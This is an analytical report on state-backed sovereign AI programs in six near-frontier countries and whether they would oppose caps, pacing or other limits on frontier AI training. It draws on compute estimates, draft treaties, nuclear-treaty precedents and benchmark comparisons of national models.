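# Sovereign AI programs in six near-frontier states and their stance on limits to frontier AI

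## What sovereign AI programs and frontier limits are

A sovereign AI program is a state-backed effort to bring AI chips, data, models or skills under national control. Governments start them because American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and most other countries either pay for access or download whatever those companies choose to release. The term "frontier" refers to both these models and their developers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, listed one sovereign AI project in its index in January 2023 and 184, across 67 countries, by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026).

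A separate debate concerns frontier limits, which are rules that stop or delay the building of more capable models. Some researchers have drafted treaties that would forbid large training runs. Others want the leading developers to slow down together. Both debates involve the countries that are spending heavily to catch up, including France, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan. Each is a near-frontier state, meaning a state other than the United States and China that has, or is seriously funding, its own large models or large AI data centres.

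### What it takes to build a large model

A large AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers train it by running huge quantities of text, code and images through it on specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Compute is the processing power this takes. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, so a run of 10^25 FLOP uses 10 trillion trillion of them. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also requires chips.

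The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending has since grown a great deal. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front.

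That last figure understates the commitment, because servers age quickly. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three. A government that buys only one generation of chips will stay near the frontier for a few years at most.

Staying somewhat behind the frontier is far cheaper. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) states that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. A determined state can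 therefore always build last year's model, but it cannot easily keep up with the frontier.

A government can own some of the inputs, including the site, the power station and the grid connection. The London institute Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers (influential states other than the two leading AI powers) their best leverage. The Gulf states have cheap energy, but power is a constraint elsewhere. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, thirty gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and half of France's, though there is still room for a few gigawatt-sized sites.

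A government can also own some of the data. Anyone can collect the public web, but state archives, health records and broadcasts in the national language are held by institutions that a government can direct or persuade. It mostly has to buy chips, or rent them by the hour from a cloud company. It can only subsidise people, through doctoral places, visas and salaries, and they leave. Britain nurtured the AI company DeepMind, and Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Money is the easiest input for a rich state to supply, at home or abroad. For example, Abu Dhabi's state-owned fund MGX is a partner in the large AI campus that France is building.

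### Sovereign AI, layer by layer

Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, a definition loose enough for nearly any government to claim some degree of sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a hard version, in which every component is domestic, from a soft one, in which a state keeps limited control over its dependencies and some regulatory power over its suppliers. The soft version is affordable but may give a false sense of security, because the suppliers keep most of the leverage.

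Chip supply already rules out the hard version. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Even the United States depends on ASML and TSMC.

Stanford HAI researchers point out that "compute sovereignty" can refer to the territory a data centre stands on, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the chip supplier. Stargate UAE, a very large site in Abu Dhabi, is sovereign by the first definition but not by the third, because its chips are American. Most countries have little AI compute. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* cites research that found cloud regions with AI chips in only 33 countries, of which only 24 had the infrastructure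 to train models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Models look more attainable because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models. Most national projects that disclose their starting point take a foreign open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on local data. About 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index now start from scratch, a record share, but all of these lag far behind the frontier. Roughly two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter count is a crude guide to quality, but a fortyfold gap probably reflects a real difference. The advantage of downloading a model over renting one is that its maker cannot switch it off,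 though the maker can still withhold the next one.

Governments have the most to work with in national data but have done the least with it. Only 5% of the projects that CNAS added in the first half of 2026 concern data. The remaining layer is rules, which a state writes itself, but their reach is limited. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that middle powers must govern models built by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax. Only 22% of the provisions the paper maps are in binding law.

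Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes "partial sovereignty" as the normal condition and examines why each country wants control and at which layers. The possible motives are national interest (security and growth), technological sovereignty (not depending on foreigners) and soft power. CSET classes France as seeking technological sovereignty. France has its own model developers, designs some chips, and partners with Nvidia and AMD for the hardware it lacks. India has all three motives and runs home-grown language models largely on American chips and clouds.

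Chatham House divides AI into primary building blocks (the technical foundations) and secondary ones such as energy, industry, talent and public trust. It concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the two superpowers, and sets out four routes for other states. They can specialise in one indispensable part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML; align with a superpower, as the UAE has with Washington; share capacity with neighbours, as EU members do; or hedge between suppliers, as Japan does.

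Neither framework supports much of the hard version of sovereign AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think a state with little existing capability can realistically buy control over inference, meaning domestic machines that run licensed or open-weight models for government and critical infrastructure. They put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The six near-frontier states are all trying for more than control over inference.

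### Four kinds of rule

Arguments about limiting AI often run together rules that work quite differently and send the bill to different people.

A cap forbids training above a stated amount of compute or capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets one at 10^24 FLOP. It would also require monitoring of runs from 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week. The cap is lower than the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP already used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Other drafts are much looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure above which training would be illegal, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

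Which developers a compute cap would constrain depends on its level. By outside estimates, Mistral, the leading French developer, has stayed below 10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^27 would leave it room to grow at least tenfold and would bind the leaders first. A ceiling of 10^24 would force every developer of large models to stop, French and American alike. A ceiling at any level may also freeze the ranking of states once the leaders reach it, an objection known as lock-in.

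Pacing slows frontier development through tests, waiting periods or agreed schedules, without setting a fixed ceiling. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal to all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. Most of the burden falls on the leading laboratories, whose releases and revenue are delayed, and on the customers who wait. A developer some way behind might gain if the schedule does not bind it too.

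A duty threshold is a level of compute above which a developer may still build a model but must test, report or manage risk. California's Senate Bill 53 is the clearest American example. It classes a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model and imposes duties concerning catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. Only developers above the threshold pay for the staff and paperwork these duties require. Such a rule limits frontier development only to the extent that the duties delay it.

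Under export controls, a state decides who abroad may have a chip or a model, while its own developers keep building. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model did not return until 1 July. The shutdown affected foreign customers most, but it also affected Anthropic and, for a while, its American users.

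The word "caps" can be confusing because it has also been used for export controls. An American export framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, used the same figure as California, 10^26 operations, to decide which closed models needed export controls. It also put "caps" on the computing power that most countries could import. The framework would not have required any American laboratory to train a smaller model, though a country under the import quota might reasonably have seen it as a limit on its own models.

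### The question, and what would count as opposition

The states closest to the frontier may oppose limits most, because a cap would keep them in second place just as their investment began to pay off. A state with no prospect of catching up would give up little by agreeing to one.

There are reasons to doubt it. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Mistral criticises the "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence (a machine that matches human reasoning in all areas), though it also markets itself as a frontier company. A government that never planned to lead loses less from a limit set well above the level of its own models. Alliances could also matter more than distance from the frontier. A state whose data centres depend on American chips may find it prudent to share Washington's view of limits, whatever that view is.

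The six states are worth comparing because all of them are funding their own AI capacity but spending the money on different things. South Korea's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part under foreign control. India is focusing on language models for public services, and the two Gulf states have put capital and energy into very large data centres. The six also differ in general AI capacity, which the 2024 Global AI Index scores on 83 indicators. It ranked France 5th, South Korea 6th, India 10th, Japan 11th, Saudi Arabia 14th and the UAE 20th. These ranks are only a rough guide, since the index does not measure how far a country's best model trails the frontier. The index also ranked Singapore 3rd and Britain 4th, but neither is among the six, which were hand-picked and so can weaken a general claim more easily than they can prove it.

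Opposition can take the form of a vote, a law, an official statement or a lobbying position, in roughly descending order of weight. A vote against a text that contains a limit, or a refusal to sign one, is the clearest evidence, provided the limit was the reason. A law counts if the government used it to remove, weaken or postpone a proposed limit. The absence of a law tells us very little, because almost no jurisdiction has one. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, they found none outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. A minister's statement is evidence of opposition only to the kind of rule it names, so a complaint about reporting duties is weak evidence of opposition to caps. Lobbying by a national company shows what the company wants, and becomes evidence about the state when the government makes the same demand in a negotiation.

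Complaints about export controls do not count as positions on limits to frontier AI. After the June 2026 order, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. He was objecting to losing access to the frontier, and a government can share that objection whether it favours or opposes a cap.

The claim is supported if the states with the strongest models oppose caps while those with weaker models accept them. It is weakened if all six states object in similar terms, or if the most forceful objections come from a state with no large model to protect.

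## Why a state close to the frontier might oppose a cap

A government that weighs a limit on frontier AI has to set a danger that every country shares against a prize that only a few can win. A short inequality keeps the parts separate. A state supports a limit when

rL > (p − q)B + K

L is the loss the state would suffer in an AI catastrophe, and r is how much the limit would reduce the chance of one. B is the value of being at the frontier. The state's chance of getting there is p without the limit and q with it, so (p − q)B is the expected value it gives up. K is the cost of compliance, including inspections, idle chips and products that never reach the market.

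The lock-in argument is about the gap between p and q. Both are high for a leader and close to zero for a state far behind, so the gap is small in either case and only a state in between can lose much.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary. Each of three states would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The limit cuts the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, so its benefit to each state, rL, is 20. Being at the frontier is worth 100.

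| State | p | q | (p − q)B | K | Total cost | Supports the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Near-frontier state | 0.30 | 0.05 | 25 | 5 | 30 | No |
| State far behind | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The near-frontier state refuses and the other two sign. The leader's q is slightly higher than its p because the cap protects it from rivals. The near-frontier state would sign only if the cap cut the chance of catastrophe by more than three percentage points.

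This result is sensitive to the leader's K. If the leader had to leave finished data centres idle and its K rose from 15 to more than 35, the leader would lose more than the follower.

The inequality also uses the same B with and without the limit. That is reasonable if the frontier is valuable because of rank, since somebody still sells the best model under a cap. But if the value comes from what the models can do, a cap lowers B, because nobody gets the more capable ones. Suppose the capped frontier is worth 60 instead of 100. The leader then loses 0.90 × 100 − 0.95 × 60 + 15, or 48, under a cap, and the near-frontier state loses 0.30 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 + 5, or 32. Both now refuse, but the leader has more reason to. So the near-frontier state loses most only if governments care more about rank than about capability.

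Governments probably also overestimate p, since a minister who has just announced a national model is unlikely to put its chances at 2%. Even without a cap, followers may not be free to compete. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government runs a national AI project and seeks unilateral control over AI development worldwide. A follower that expected this would have a p close to zero and would give up little by accepting a cap.

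Beliefs about danger can outweigh all of these considerations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its argument on a roughly 10% chance of human extinction. A government that accepted that figure, and thought a cap would remove the whole risk, would set rL at 100 in the example. All three states would then sign, even with the less valuable frontier.

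A government can also believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still prefer a limit that binds everyone but itself. According to the draft treaty's estimates, a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without wider enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. That actor could well be in a near-frontier state, which gives such a state something to bargain with.

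### The height of the cap

If a follower's largest training run used 10^25 FLOP, its runs grow fourfold a year, and the leader is at 10^26, the follower will reach 10^26 after ln(10)/ln(4) years, or about 1.7. Without a cap, a leader growing at the same rate would be at 10^27 by then, and the follower would stay 1.7 years behind indefinitely. A cap at 10^26 would hold the leader at that level while the follower caught up.

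A cap raises this follower's chance of reaching the frontier. If the chance is 0.30 without a cap (p) and 0.60 with one (q), then (p − q)B is −30 and the total cost of the cap is −25, which is a net gain. The state would therefore support the cap even if it thought the risk of catastrophe was zero.

Fourfold annual growth is ambitious. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold, and both figures measure spending, not the size of training runs. A follower that doubled its runs each year would need 3.3 years. A cap at 10^27, the loosest of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, would let the leader keep growing for another 1.7 years. A follower growing fourfold a year would reach the cap 1.7 years after the leader.

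Under a cap below 10^25, the follower could no longer run a frontier program. A cap of 10^24 would limit its next model to a tenth of the compute its last one used. The same government could therefore reasonably campaign for one cap and against another, so a statement that it "opposes caps" is not very informative unless it specifies the level of the cap.

### What two proposed agreements would mean for a follower

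*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a cap of 10^24, which falls on the wrong side of that line. The draft would also put followers at a disadvantage because its ban covers new training. A state that had not yet built a model above the cap could never build one, while companies could keep running the 50 to 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025.

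The treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), a state could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens, which is enough to adapt a foreign open-weight model to a national language. States could therefore still pursue this cheaper kind of sovereign AI under the treaty, though with supervision.

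The supervision would be hard for a sovereign program to accept. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would be on site at the data centre and have access to the training code and data. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Governments fund these programs largely to depend less on Washington and Beijing, so K here has a political component as well as a financial one.

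The United States and China would also control the rules, because they would be the only initial members of the executive council, which could amend the treaty by consensus. Other treaty members could only make recommendations. The commentary leaves room to negotiate more seats. According to the commentary, the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other states with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the treaty suits their interests. Of the six near-frontier states, only France is a permanent member of the Security Council, though Japan or India could make a case for an executive council seat based on economic weight.

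Staying out of the treaty would be worse, because members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. They could also take "protective actions" against any state that was building superintelligence, starting with sanctions and extending, as a last resort, to cyber sabotage and military strikes. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This would apply to a country outside the treaty that trained a 10^25 FLOP model, even if it only wanted to improve a chatbot.

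Once Washington and Beijing had agreed, a follower could no longer carry on as before, and its p outside the treaty would be close to zero. A follower that wanted to resist would therefore have to do so before they agreed. Treaty members would at least find it easier to buy chips, because sales between them would have a presumption of approval, and they could train models below 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone.

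A state would have to give twelve months' notice to leave the treaty. It would also have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, so no government could build capacity under the treaty and keep it after leaving.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a shorter commitment. He assumes a compute cap among China and the NATO countries, which include France but none of the other five states. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

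If the cap has a fixed term, some of the lost prospects are only delayed. Under a five-year cap at 10^26, the follower in the example would catch up with the leader in compute after 1.7 years and stay level for the remaining 3.3. But Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend the end of the term preparing to expand. The leaders can afford to buy more chips for that expansion than anyone else.

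Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the facility. The fastest frontier data centre to date took around four months to build, so this notice period should give members time to stay ahead. The withdrawal clause is therefore meant for cases where a follower is catching up, and Finke would not recommend one if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. India or the UAE, if outside such an agreement, could gain on the leaders under a loose cap only until the leaders decided to leave.

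Easy exit is an advantage for a follower inside the agreement, because the follower could leave with its chips and staff intact. That makes joining less risky than it would be under the draft treaty.

### Whether compute is the right thing to cap

The catch-up example assumed that leaders use much more compute than followers. New information from Anthropic weakens that assumption. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its figures on how training has improved. Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said these included models that advanced the frontier and attributed many recent gains to better algorithms.

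The statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute, as the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the website LessWrong. Even so, a cap at 10^26 would have allowed most of the company's 2026 models, and a follower that reached 10^26 could match their compute without matching their quality.

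A cap low enough to stop an efficient leader would hurt an inefficient follower more. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A follower whose methods are a year out of date would need 3 × 10^25 operations to match what a leader gets from 10^25. If both had to stop at 10^25, the follower would remain behind until it learned better methods. Methods spread through papers, open-weight models and people changing jobs, so the lag might not last. But the draft treaty would slow that spread, because it also bans research that advances frontier AI.

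Falling compute requirements also mean that a cap has to keep tightening to hold capability constant. If requirements fell by a factor of three each year, a ceiling of 10^24 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the level at which the draft treaty begins monitoring. The research ban is meant to stop requirements from falling, but followers would have reason to fear that any cap they agreed to would later be lowered.

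Something similar has already happened to a threshold that triggers legal duties. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point for California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, as IT之家 reports. McCandlish argued that the higher figure alone could miss capable models. Anthropic expects the lower one to affect it more than most other developers because it believes it trains more efficiently. The change would add duties without prohibiting anything, but it shows how a threshold set for the leading developers can later be lowered to cover those behind them.

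BackslashN regards Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for most proposed international agreements, which rely on verifying compute, because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models may still need 10^26 FLOP or more. If backslashN is right, a compute cap gives every state less protection, so r falls. A follower's p may also rise, because the follower needs fewer chips to compete. Both changes make refusing a cap more attractive.

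A limit could instead apply to a measure of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Each laboratory would agree not to pass a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed another form of this approach, known as pacing. A limit on loss would suit a follower better than a compute cap, because a developer with less efficient methods could compensate by using more compute.

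Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its models that way, and the leaders have the most money to do so.

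### Other explanations for the same opposition

A government near the frontier might oppose a cap for reasons that have little to do with lock-in. The leading states may resist a cap most, as they do in the example when the capped frontier is worth less. According to the draft treaty, adopting it would mean giving up America's technological lead, and neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If the leaders do resist most, resistance increases the closer a state is to the lead, and the six near-frontier states should voice milder opposition than the two superpowers.

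A government's position on a cap could instead depend on its need for American chips, which Washington can withhold. If so, its position is likely to change when Washington's does, regardless of what has happened to its own models. The Gulf states are likely to follow Washington most closely because of their very large data centres.

A government that opposes a cap to protect a national AI company would probably also object to reporting duties and testing, since all three cost money. A state might also oppose a cap to protect companies that supply AI chips or their components. The draft treaty would let the executive council limit the annual production of AI chips, and would require monitoring of factories that make the high-bandwidth memory used in those chips. Samsung and SK Hynix are among the few makers of that memory, so South Korea could have a strong objection even if it had no large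 model of its own.

A state's position may also depend on how dangerous it thinks frontier AI is. A government that puts r near zero will oppose any limit that has a downside, however close it is to the frontier. Finke expects states with a stronger belief in large-scale risk to put less weight on sovereignty, and points out that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept unprecedented international inspections. If a state's position depends on its beliefs about risk, it should change after a serious accident or a change of minister, even if the country's distance from the frontier stays the same.

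The best way to separate lock-in from these explanations is to compare a government's responses to caps at different levels. A state worried about lock-in should reject a cap at or below its own level and welcome one slightly above it that stops the leaders. Opposition to every cap suggests another motive. The test is imperfect, because a national company would also want its rivals stopped, but it distinguishes lock-in from deference to Washington or disbelief in the danger.

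### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, fixed states' status by a cutoff date. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India had the scientists and reactors to build one by then but had not done so. It refused to sign a treaty that it considered discriminatory, tested a device in 1974 and has never joined. India's response is close to what the lock-in argument predicts.

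France fits less well. The treaty offered it the higher status because it had tested a bomb in 1960, but it stayed out until 1992 because French governments wanted a nuclear policy independent of the superpowers. Dependence on an ally explains Japan and South Korea better than closeness to the threshold does. Both had the industrial base to attempt a bomb, but they ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s while relying on American protection. The United States had also pressed South Korea to give up a weapons program.

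The comparison between the nuclear treaty and AI fails in several places. The treaty could offer its members reactors in return for giving up bombs because the two are separable, but a frontier model is both the commercial product and the possible hazard. The nuclear threshold is also fixed, whereas the AI frontier will have advanced by the time a country reaches today's level in two years, unless a cap prevents that.

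A compute cap would also set the same limit for every country, although letting the leaders keep their existing models would have some of the effect of the 1967 cut-off in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India was able to refuse to join the NPT, accept restrictions on nuclear trade and build a bomb anyway. The draft AI treaty treats a single superintelligence built by a non-member as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and its protective actions would leave a country little room to do the same with AI.

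The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer in form because it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000 and France 175,000. Japan, the strongest of the followers, accepted its lower limit for more than a decade before giving notice in 1934 that it would leave. However, Japan could object to unequal quotas, whereas neither of the two AI proposals sets a different ceiling for each country.

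## How far behind the frontier the six states are

Testing the lock-in argument requires a measure of which states are closest to the frontier. The ranking changes a great deal depending on whether the measure is a country's models, the compute that went into them or the chips inside its borders.

### The lag of the best open-weight models

The best open-weight models are a useful baseline because any government can download them. A national model that scores below them may still be worth building, for independence or to train engineers, but it brings the country no closer to the frontier than downloading one of them would.

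*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

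A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag of a country whose main developer releases one large model a year would swing by months even if the country was keeping pace. Raschka also counts only models the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lags are probably longer.

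Other tests also give lags longer than three months, so that figure is best read as the low end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in the first part of the year. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some developers probably train on material that resembles the public questions, deliberately or not.

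### The best domestic models

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general questions. Since version 5, released on 27 October, tests with private questions or answers have made up 60% of it. Claude Opus 5.5 led that version with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, Kimi had 46, and the best models whose weights were already public had 32.

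*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) compares 23 models, and Mistral's newest, Large 4, ranks tenth with a score of 26. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 even on its lowest effort setting, where each task costs about a tenth as much as on the highest. Index points do not convert directly into months, but Large 4 scores below Kimi, so it matches an older generation of closed models than Kimi does and is almost certainly more than Kimi's 93 days behind.

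A few weeks earlier, a preview of the same model, Large 4, scored 38 on the previous version of the index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 55 for Kimi, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). After Artificial Analysis changed the tests, the preview fell to 25, Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, and twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Public questions may have inflated open models' earlier scores. Open models are also weak at some of the new tasks, such as running scientific workflows in a terminal, where the best model with released weights scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

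Mistral trained the preview for about three more weeks before releasing the weights on 29 October. Mistral says this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, from 28.3% to 41%. That test makes up a tenth of the index, so the gain adds about 1.3 points, close to the one-point rise in the overall score.

*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's tests ranked Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China. No South Korean, Japanese, Indian, Emirati or Saudi model that the company had tested by 9 October can therefore have scored above 38 on the older index. This upper bound applies to the finalists in South Korea's national model contest only if the company had tested them, and any of the five countries may have produced a stronger model since. It also does not show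 how the five countries rank against each other.

A model's size is weak evidence of how far it is behind the frontier. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists India's Sarvam 105B among the releases of early 2026. It has about a tenth as many parameters as Large 4, which has just over a trillion.

The index is also a poor test of what some of these programs are for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a multilingual test, Global-MMLU-Lite, among the evaluations that do not count towards the index, so a model that handled Hindi or Arabic better than any American one would score little higher for it.

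### Macron's claim about Mistral

If the frontier means the most capable models in existence, Mistral is behind it, although Emmanuel Macron has counted the company among the world's few frontier developers. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 ranked 64th of 225 models on the older index, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). In the French trade press, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) concedes that the model cannot rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

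In its launch post, Mistral itself claimed only that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe, which leaves out Chinese models. Even that claim now looks doubtful, because the preview only tied with Muse Spark Open, from the American company Meta, on version 5 of the index. Amazon then released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Raschka puts Ergo ahead of every other American open-weight model. Ergo is therefore probably ahead of Large 4 too, in which case Mistral is more than six months behind the frontier.

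Mistral does better in cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest result of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. But Maier points out that several leading closed models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score near zero because they refuse the task. A country that wants a model for its own cyber defence might still prefer one that will carry out such tasks.

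Macron's claim is more defensible if he means that Mistral leads everyone outside the two superpowers, which it did in October. His belief may also matter more than the scores, because it could lead France to overestimate how much it would lose under a cap.

### Training compute

Most proposed caps would apply to training compute, which developers seldom publish. Outsiders estimate it from which chips a developer used and for how long, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on.

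Mistral trained Large 4 on about 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (商傳媒 rounds this to 4,000) for around two months. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. Two months is about 5.2 × 10^6 seconds, which gives

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP may be somewhat high. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter per token, that total would mean training on nearly 70 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 used about 15 trillion. But the total could be higher if Mistral used an 8-bit format, in which chips run about twice as fast. A reasonable guess is about 10^25 FLOP, which could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

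A run of that size is about ten times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 and within roughly a factor of ten of 10^26. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models below 10^26. Mistral could therefore look only modestly behind the leaders in compute, even though its score is less than half of theirs.

Comparisons between countries are even cruder. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and assigns each to the country where its main developer is based. A training run at that threshold costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a country could have a dozen such models and still have none as large as Large 4. Comparisons are also harder when a national model is built on a foreign open-weight model, because most of its training compute was used abroad.

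Poleg adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it as of August 2026. The six states share the remainder with the rest of the world.

### Chips inside the border and chips under national ownership

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The estimate is based on customs records, which are a good guide because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the rest of the world is falling further behind.

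Customs data can also mislead. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are weak, so a simple chip count would overstate its share of compute. Smuggling also distorts the data, because some smuggled chips would appear in the records of the countries they passed through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

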